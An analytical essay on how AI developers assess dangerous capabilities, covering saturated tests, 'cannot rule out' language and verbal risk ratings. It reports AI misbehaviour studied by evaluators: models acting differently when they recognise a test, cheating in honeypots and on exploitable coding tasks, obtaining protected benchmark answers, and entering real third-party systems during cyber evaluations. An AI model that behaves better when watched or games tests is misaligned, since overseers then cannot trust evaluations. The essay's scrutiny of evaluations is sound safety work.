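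Experts can also disagree about the same model. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated the help from Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, the score for help no better than textbooks or a simple web search. With so few raters, a reader can't tell whether the third expert found a real weakness or used the model badly.

The next model, Mythos 5.2, went through similar exercises before its release in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to its product and tools and not necessarily to the model. The low feasibility scores may therefore partly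 reflect an elicitation problem that better software would remove.

None of these exercises shows how to convert a score on a written test into a chance of success in the laboratory. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in 2025 did measure practical work, but developers have since replaced the models it used.

### Tests that models nearly always pass

Many dangerous-capability tests are "rule-out" tests, whose tasks are easier than the ability of concern. A model that fails them presumably lacks that ability, but one that passes may or may not have it, so the tests can reassure a developer only while models fail. When a model passes nearly all the tasks, which testers call saturation, its score no longer shows the limit of its ability. A model that scores 99 out of 100 might barely manage the hardest task, or it might be able to do much harder ones.

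When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for automated AI research, its threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model exceeded most of the marks Anthropic had set for short tasks, and roughly reached the level beyond which benchmarks could no longer straightforwardly rule out that ability. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, based mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It repeated a warning from the Opus 4.5 card that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult", but gave no figure for how much confidence it had lost.

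None of the 16 employees thought that Opus 4.6, with current or near-future tools, could replace an entry-level researcher. Even if they were a random sample of the staff, zero out of 16 would be compatible with about one in six employees thinking it could. Some of the 16 also thought the model might already be close to the threshold if it had powerful enough scaffolding. The answer therefore depended on how well the model's abilities were elicited, which the saturated tests had not settled either.

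By September Anthropic was relying on broader evidence. It judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its research-automation threshold because it had not seen AI double the pace of its progress for a sustained period, and because the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. A speed-up has no maximum score, so it can't saturate as a fixed test does, but it is harder to measure. In November, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by up to 3. The central estimate is just short of a doubling and the upper one is well above it. But METR may not have been measuring the same thing as Anthropic, since faster research doesn't always bring equally fast progress.

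In a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Simulated people may be easier or harder to persuade than real ones.

Developers can write harder tests, as Anthropic did for several of the safeguard evaluations in the Opus 4.6 card. Anthropic also wrote that it might build longer research tasks, but that judgements about capability may have to depend more on experts. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's risk assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thought they led to good decisions most of the time. He agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but wanted to know what result would have changed the verdict. He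 also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness usually makes a model look less dangerous than it is, on capability tests and safety tests alike. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do not assume that a model changes its behaviour deliberately, because it could pick up the pattern from training data about people who act differently when assessed.

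Fan and colleagues gave models 313 forbidden requests, with varying amounts of information about being under evaluation. Another model checked each model's reasoning for signs that it had recognised the test. Without any added information, DeepSeek-V3 responded safely to 55% of the requests and showed recognition in 3% of cases. When the prompt described the evaluation in full, it responded safely every time and showed recognition in 94% of cases. With the same change in prompt, DeepSeek-R1's recognition rate rose from 6% to 80%, but its rate of safe responses rose only from 1% to 34%. In a version that included records of recent evaluations, R1 showed recognition in 92% of cases and responded safely in 7%. Models that often show recognition of a test may therefore change their behaviour a lot or hardly at all.

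System cards mostly report how often models recognize tests. The simplest measure is how often a model writes that it may be in a test, and Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by doing so less often. Mowshowitz's earlier commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's caveat that other analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. A falling rate may therefore mean only that the model writes about its suspicions less.

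For the same card, Anthropic also inhibited the model's internal representations of being in a test, then ran behavioural audits, deception tests and a biology-knowledge test. By comparing the model's behaviour with and without the inhibition, testers can estimate the effect of test awareness as well as its frequency. The estimate may be wrong if the intervention suppresses awareness only partly or disturbs something else. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that awareness was not distorting the results much, but added "Yet", suggesting that this could change.

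The Mythos 5.2 card of November 2026 measures frequency more directly. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
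| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that awareness influenced a choice in more than two-fifths of the Mythos 5.2 audits. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The post also criticises the card's wording as too confusing to establish how common awareness was. If the model refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, the safety results would look too good, but the change might not matter if the model only explained itself more fully.

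*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside experiment which suggests that the effect can be large. The experiment used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2, the general-access configuration of the same model, cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

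The author calls these results very tentative. They come from a few days' work on a single honeypot, with a line chosen because it had looked most telling in earlier work. They can't provide a general correction factor, and the 34% may be too low if the model sometimes suspected a test without the extra line. Fable 5.2's cheating rate was close to zero in most of the author's honeypots, but it also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, so a developer who relied on those honeypots alone would have been too optimistic.

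A model's awareness that it is being tested can also inflate its score. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the test and obtained the protected answers. In a revised edition of the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic lowered a BrowseComp score from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding unintended solutions. Such numerical corrections are rare, and this one was possible because testers could identify the affected answers. A behavioural audit has no comparable list of correct answers, because nobody knows what the model would have done if it had not suspected a test.

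### The case for naming a gap without measuring it

In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its thresholds, partly because some aspects of the thresholds are fundamentally uncertain or need more sophisticated measurement. If a developer can't yet measure how much a test misses, an invented figure would look more precise than it is. If the developer instead says that a score is a lower bound, readers at least know that the model can probably do more than the score shows. Readers could also use OpenAI's list of missing GPT-4 experiments to see what evidence to ask for.

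A developer can also take a precaution whether or not a model has reached a capability threshold, which makes the model's exact distance from the threshold matter less. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic promised sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5. It explained in the next card that it did not want compliance with its policy to depend on difficult and subjective assessments of capability.

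However, a developer can copy a caveat from one card to the next while the gap it describes grows. Anthropic repeated its warning about rule-out tests word for word in the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards, so readers could not tell from the wording whether the problem had worsened. The argument that a gap cannot be measured is also stronger for some gaps than for others. Nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a model's help can build a real biological weapon, and a saturated test gives no information about harder tasks. But testers can compare two scaffolds, or a model's behaviour with and without signs of a test, and report the difference as a partial estimate. These comparisons can be expensive, as peralice notes, but Anthropic has already run versions of both.

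## What does it mean that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability?

A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability has failed to show that its model lacks the capability, but has not necessarily found that the model has it. The consequences depend on whether the developer was supposed to show that the capability was present or that it was absent, and developers have not been consistent about that.

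### Two burdens of proof

In the Claude 4 card of May 2025, Anthropic distinguished rule-out tests from rule-in tests, which are meant to establish that a model has crossed a threshold. Most of its dangerous-capability testing consisted of rule-out tests. Rule-in tests set a higher bar, requiring consistent, reliable performance, and are much harder to run because they usually involve trials with human participants.

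For two long virology tasks, Anthropic decided in advance that a score below 50% would rule the capability out, a score above 80% would rule it in, and anything between would call for more evaluation. A model that scored 65% would count as below the capability threshold if the burden of proof were on whoever says the model is dangerous, because its score is not above 80%. The same score would put the model above the threshold if the burden were on whoever says it is safe, because the score is not below 50%.

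Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. This leads to precautionary classification, in which a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the developer cannot show that it hasn't.

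### Claude Opus 4

The best-known case is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had never used before. The protections included classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 needed these protections, but it wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could not rule out the need. It said it was still evaluating the question and might go back to the weaker ASL-2 protections.

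After releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and before testing Opus 4, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it had to use them, and to start finding their faults. The tests gave it further reason, because Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

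The most direct evidence came from a trial that tested whether a Claude model could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Such trials were uncommon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, listed one for Anthropic and none for the others, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial the year before.

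| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis had indicated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Anthropic used similar limits for the trial, which it described as a much weaker proxy for a real attempt. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it close enough to the limit that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, even though every participant's plan contained critical failures.

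The ± figures support that caution, although Anthropic does not say in its account of the trial what they measure. If they are standard deviations, which describe the spread of individual scores, then with about nine people per group the 95% interval for the Opus 4 ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% intervals around each average, the interval for the ratio runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8. On the second reading, however, the interval for Sonnet 4 also includes 2.8, running from about 0.9 to 3.0, and Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar.

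The upper limit was a ratio of 5, which no model could have reached if the maximum score was 100%. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. The trial could therefore have ruled the capability out or left the question open, but it could not have ruled it in.

Other results were mixed. On the two virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, just above the rule-in bar, and 0.72, in the middle zone. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. It scored above human experts on a set of virology questions with images, but so had Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. Anthropic gave no formula for combining these results, so the overall classification was a judgement.

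Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 4 shows how easily the burden of proof can shift. The model scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, both between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds. Anthropic commented, correctly, that the model remained below the rule-in threshold, but a developer that has to show safety needs the model to be below the rule-out threshold. Anthropic had other grounds for leaving Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, including the trial and Deloitte's finding that the model performed much like Sonnet 3.7 in expert red-teaming. However, the trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4, and Anthropic planned more testing, which it did not expect to change the result.

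A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The protections are the same, but in the second case the developer hasn't claimed that the model reached ASL-3, so it can later remove the protections without contradicting itself.

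Anthropic has not removed Opus 4's ASL-3 protections. By its February 2026 *Risk Report*, it was using Opus 4 as the reference point and applying ASL-3 protections to models with similar or greater general capabilities. *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty* (Samadi, 2026) analyses the passage. Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests to compare models, and kept the expensive uplift trials for weaker models whose status was unclear. It had turned a provisional decision about Opus 4 into a rule for later models without resolving the question that made the decision provisional, and it still described significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors really posed.

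### ChatGPT agent and the Gemini alerts

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic's. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which could do research, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which its Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that OpenAI did this as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines High.

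OpenAI's "no definitive evidence" and Anthropic's "cannot rule out" led to the same treatment, but the first means the company lacked proof that its model was dangerous, while the second means it lacked proof that its model was safe. OpenAI's phrase would also be true of a harmless system. Neither company gave a probability, and a reader can't tell from the phrases which company was more worried.

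Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches them. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. That August, it also reported an early-warning alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

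Readers learn from an alert, but not from "cannot rule out", that the model has passed a fixed point the developer set below the dangerous level. How useful this is depends on the gap between the two. An alert set at half the dangerous level may come years early, while at 95%, measurement error alone could hide that a model has already reached the dangerous level. Readers therefore need the scores as well as the developer's conclusion, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gave only a brief overview and withheld results.

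OpenAI's later wording leads with its safeguards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) says the company is releasing the model with its "strongest set of safeguards to date". OpenAI could have strengthened its safeguards because it had stronger evidence of danger, or it could have been as uncertain as before and improved its engineering.

### Doubt about the higher threshold

Once a developer treats its models as over one threshold, the question becomes whether they have crossed the next. Anthropic now calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, much as the ASL-3 threshold did, and CB-2 covers novel weapons. The Mythos Preview card of April 2026 was the first under a revised policy that put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall risk. In it, Anthropic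 judged that the model had probably crossed CB-1. The company's statements about the higher threshold, which had other names and definitions in 2025, became less confident over time.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgement on the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Confidently ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Not crossed, but confident rule-outs are becoming harder |
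| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Not crossed, a judgement held "with some uncertainty" |

Each time Anthropic was unsure whether a model had reached the higher threshold, it left the model at its current level. In May 2025, by contrast, it had moved Opus 4 up a level because it was unsure about the lower threshold. A year later, it found the higher threshold harder to judge than before, but still did not move the model up. This may be because it thought the newer models were further from the higher threshold than Opus 4 had been from the lower one, but it did not publish distances that would let a reader check.

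The doubt did have some practical effect. Anthropic mentioned its uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 in the same sentence as its decision to give Fable 5.1, the general-access configuration, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, which went beyond the earlier ones. A model can therefore get extra safeguards without getting a higher classification, so the classification alone doesn't show how well protected it is.

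Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, is the clearest example of classification by comparison. Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Those weaknesses limited its ability to stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards.

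This argument is reasonable, and it is more specific than "cannot rule out" because Anthropic names what the model would have to do better. But it relies on the earlier judgement of Mythos 5.1, so if Anthropic's few experts misjudged that model, they probably misjudged Opus 5.5 in the same direction. Outside testing did not check this independently. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before release, but it studied only the model's effect on AI research and did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

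The definition of the higher threshold also changed. In the Claude 4 card, the threat was substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Six months later, the definition included raising a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post that quotes it. By early 2026 the wording centred on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of the policy, a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records this last change and Anthropic's description of it as a clarification, not a substantive revision.

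The timing makes that description hard to assess. The change appears in the Opus 4.8 card of 28 May 2026. Twelve days later, in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross CB-2. That sentence comes close to describing a model that crosses the threshold if the test is whether the model gives significant help to a capable team, but not if the test is whether it can replace the best specialists from start to finish. The new wording may state what Anthropic's testers had always meant, and significant help is not the same as help with a novel weapon. But a threshold is supposed to be set in advance, and a developer that makes one more precise while a model is approaching it can hardly show that the model's results did not influence the change. In its August report, Anthropic listed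 the "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy, along with an updated threshold for automated AI research.

### What the phrase implies about probability

The phrase "cannot rule out" gives little information about likelihood, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before any testing, experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help a novice build a weapon. Suppose also that a test flags 90% of models that have this ability and 30% of models that lack it.

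Imagine 1,000 models in this position. Of the 200 that have the ability, the test flags 180. Of the 800 that lack it, the test flags 240. That makes 420 flagged models, of which 180, or 43%, are really capable. The other 580 include only 20 capable ones, or about 3%. In the form known as Bayes' theorem, the calculation for a flagged model is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

A developer could truthfully say that it cannot rule out the ability for either model. Few people would call even a 3% chance of helping someone build a biological weapon negligible. The phrase is therefore compatible with a probability of 3%, 43% or 90%.

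A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a capability is reporting a decision, which depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on the probability that the model has the capability. If leaving a capable model unprotected is 50 times as bad as needlessly protecting a harmless one, protection is worthwhile whenever the probability is above about 2%, and both models should get it. If it is only ten times as bad, the cut-off rises to about 9% and only the flagged model qualifies. Two developers with identical evidence could therefore make different announcements because they disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

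The starting estimate matters just as much. With the same test and the same flag, experts who began at 5% would end at 14%, and experts who began at 50% would end at 75%. If weak elicitation means the test catches only 60% of capable models, an unflagged model still has a 12.5% chance of being capable, nearly four times as high as before. A developer could make "cannot rule out" much more informative by stating roughly what probability would have counted as ruling out the capability. None of the announcements about Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent gave such a figure.

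### The case for precaution, and what critics want

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the Opus 4 decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* when it was announced. He said the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it was unsure whether it could rule out a risk. He said the model was close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the risk, but that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky.

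There are good arguments for this. Anthropic had to decide before the release, and the evidence would not have been conclusive by then. It noted that settling a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, so a company that waits for proof of danger will tend to wait longest with the models that matter most. An exact probability might also have misled readers, because the company did not know how uplift in a written exercise carries over to the real world, and the experts it surveyed disagreed about how much of a barrier hands-on laboratory skill is. But Anthropic also said that its best estimates of real-world uplift came from a probabilistic model, so it had at least some numbers from which to publish a range.

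The phrase also had practical consequences. Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters and security measures that the model would not otherwise have needed. Such measures hinder legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5's safeguards by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The company continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic would have had little reason to accept these drawbacks if it were using "cannot rule out" merely as a form of words.

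Critics mostly accept the decisions but object that developers have not stated a standard of proof. Anthropic did not say how far below 2.8 the Opus 4 ratio would have had to be to rule out the capability, or what "sufficiently far below" a threshold means in general. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the tests supported the ASL-3 decision at all. In February 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he thought Anthropic had been right to release that model under ASL-3, but that its process "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers about later models.

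The same objection applies to the most recent decision, on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz quotes results that could support either verdict. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a scenario about rare earths. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overrating the novelty of small variations. Anthropic gave the failures more weight, and Mowshowitz agreed with its conclusion. But without a rule fixed beforehand, another team could have given more weight to the participants' answers.

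*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on LessWrong by outside reviewers, gives a similar assessment of the evidence. It agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2 but finds that the judgement depends too heavily on a few human experts, possibly fewer than ten. The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in one automated test of RNA sequence design. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, whose allowance of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) would cost about $50. They were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside check of its biology conclusions, although it had given outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy.

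Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had made a sharper version of this complaint about Opus 4.5. He thought the model was very likely below the higher biology threshold, but mostly for reasons not in the card, such as its similarity to earlier models. He would have been much less sure from the card alone. The biology conclusion seemed to him to rest mainly on a text-based uplift trial in which the model had come extremely close to the threshold, and he found the tests so hard to interpret that he could not tell how much confidence the trial deserved. He wanted third parties to review the tests and the conclusion. He also said he would find it fairly reasonable for Anthropic to admit that good evaluation was too hard and that it was making a best guess that gave the public little assurance.

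Anthropic had partly answered the point about legibility in the Claude 4 card. It considers some of its thresholds and results for weapons tests too sensitive to publish, but shares the complete assessment with its outside red-teaming and pre-deployment testing partners. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most fields, since a detailed account of where a model's weapons advice fails could help someone correct that advice. That reason does not justify withholding the meaning of a ± sign or the level of confidence a company requires, neither of which would help an attacker. And a partner who has seen the full assessment can reassure the public only by publishing a verdict on it. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision cited the example of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had reported on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports after seeing the non-public data and putting follow-up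 questions to the company.

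## What do ratings such as "low" and "very low" mean?

A verbal rating is a risk level given in words, such as "low" or "very low", without a number. Anthropic ends its risk assessments with verbal ratings, which reach more people than the reasoning behind them. When the company changed one in August 2026, most press coverage led with the change, according to The Next Web.

### Anthropic's ratings since October 2025

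The series began in October 2025 with a pilot report, in which Anthropic (2025) rated only the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and similar models. The company-wide Risk Report of February 2026 rated four threats. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave a new sabotage rating for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model available only to selected customers. Anthropic published the second company-wide report in August.

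| Threat | October 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Very low, but not completely negligible | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Low |
| Automated research and development | Not rated | Very low | Not rated | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Not rated | Very low but not negligible | Not rated | Low |
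| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Not rated | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty | Not rated | No change reported |

The rating in the second row, automated research, rose one step, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic's February summary table has "very low", and METR (2026) gave the same wording when it reviewed that part of the report in May, as did METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) instead says that automated research stayed at "low" and counts two threats as having moved up, misalignment and non-novel weapons. The blogger may have relied on a sentence below the February table, where Anthropic summarized three ratings of "very low" and one of "low" by writing that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models".

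The phrases are ordinary English, not points on a scale, so small differences in wording are not evidence of a trend. The pilot report describes the risk as "not completely negligible" in its summary and "not negligible" in its introduction, and Bowman and colleagues called it "not fully negligible" in their announcement.

The ratings in the first row also cover slightly different things. In February the threat included honest mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations. In April Anthropic excluded these mistakes, which would tend to lower the rating, but widened the outcome from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful", which would tend to raise it. The models changed too, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and in August to Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2.

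### Novel weapons: the doubt stated separately

February's entry for novel weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", separates the level of risk from the strength of the evidence, which is unusual in this series. It means that the risk is low on Anthropic's best guess, but that new evidence could change that guess considerably. "Very low but not negligible" is worded similarly, but its second half only adds that the risk is above zero and does not indicate how strong the evidence is.

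Anthropic could have said more about where the doubt came from, because its phrase "inherently uncertain threat model" covers two sources. The threat itself is uncertain, as Anthropic says, because it involves weapons that do not yet exist and damage far beyond that of COVID-19. No test of a model would remove that doubt. But the rating also depended on a judgement that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make such weapons, and better tests could have made that judgement more certain.

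Uncertainty about a low risk is also lopsided. If the best guess is one in 10,000, the true figure can't be below zero, but it could be about one in 100. A rating of "low, but uncertain" is therefore less reassuring than it may sound.

The pilot report stated its confidence separately from its risk rating. Anthropic was "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment and "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had neither consistent dangerous goals nor the ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. It was "not highly confident" that its sabotage tests had brought out the model's full ability. Readers can use these statements to see which part of the case to worry about, but the statements are easily lost when someone quotes the rating, because they are not part of it.

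### April and August: what moved the rating

In April Anthropic judged that the risk had risen. It wrote that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model to date, but that it was also much more capable than earlier models and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought tolerable at this level of capability but not for stronger models. It still rated the risk "very low" but added "higher than for previous models". The addition helps because the category is evidently wide enough to include an increase that Anthropic thought worth reporting. But readers still can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

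Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), as first published on 7 April, rated risks "very low" and said Anthropic believed it had an achievable path to keeping them low. Three days later, Anthropic amended this to a belief only in a path to "significant improvement", and only for the kinds of failure found in Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not change the rating, which is reasonable because the rating was about the present and the amendment was about the future. But both versions refer to *keeping* risks "low" just after rating them "very low", so Anthropic was either prepared to accept an increase in risk or using the two terms loosely.

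In August, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low" and attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real third-party systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July and identified the fourth in August. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not know about it when it rated the risk of sabotage "very low" in the February report.

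Yet Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as The Next Web reports. It raised the rating in August because it was less sure of those arguments, whereas in April it had left the rating unchanged even though the risk had gone up. A reader who followed only the ratings would conclude that little happened in April and that the models became more dangerous in August.

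Raising a rating because of doubt can be right. When an event is supposed to be very rare, much of the remaining risk lies in the possibility that the argument for its rarity is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with the higher rating on these grounds and wrote that he would have chosen "low" even if he had centrally accepted all the company's claims. But readers can't tell from "low" alone whether good evidence points to a somewhat larger risk or weaker evidence still points to a very small one. If Anthropic meant the second, it could have reused the wording of its February entry for novel weapons, "very low, but with substantial uncertainty."

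The one-word rating also left out a disagreement that readers could learn about only from a review Anthropic published. The company had asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review the draft, with access to internal documents and messages. According to that review, the decision to raise the level "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

### The rating that Anthropic took back

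Events seldom show whether a rating of a rare catastrophe was right. For example, a year without a biological attack is likely whether the yearly chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. It is better to check whether the factual claims behind a rating are true, and those behind one of the February ratings turned out to be false.

Anthropic's February rating for non-novel weapons, "very low but not negligible", relied partly on classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time. From May 2025 until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors talk to Claude models and give feedback on their answers. The gap had been open for about nine months when Anthropic published the rating. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could notice the problem from the usual records.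 Roughly 50,000 people had access to Claude models this way, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that employed them had no screening capable of stopping even the less skilled attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 go through everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to find weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attempts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but still retroactively raised the February rating from "very low" to "low".

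Those two conclusions can both be true, because the review of the transcripts covered what the contractors had done, while a risk rating also covers what they could have done. According to a footnote, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026. Anthropic also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". If that increased likelihood contributed to the revised rating, "low" again includes an allowance for problems Anthropic doesn't know about.

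Anthropic did not warn readers of this in February. It attached "substantial uncertainty" to novel weapons but expressed no similar uncertainty about non-novel ones, where the mistake was. Better tests of the classifiers would not have helped much either. The safeguards listed in February included bug bounties and other attempts to defeat the filters, but these only show how well the filters work when they are running. Anthropic now writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". This was a failure of completeness, in the terms used earlier, and an author can't easily allow a margin for a risk they haven't listed.

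Within six months, one of four ratings turned out to have been one step too low. A single case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and Anthropic found and published the error itself, which a company mainly interested in looking good would not have done. But the other ratings may contain similar errors that nobody has found. It seems sensible to read "very low" as conditional on the safeguards working as described, and to expect that occasionally they won't.

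### Whether the words have numbers behind them

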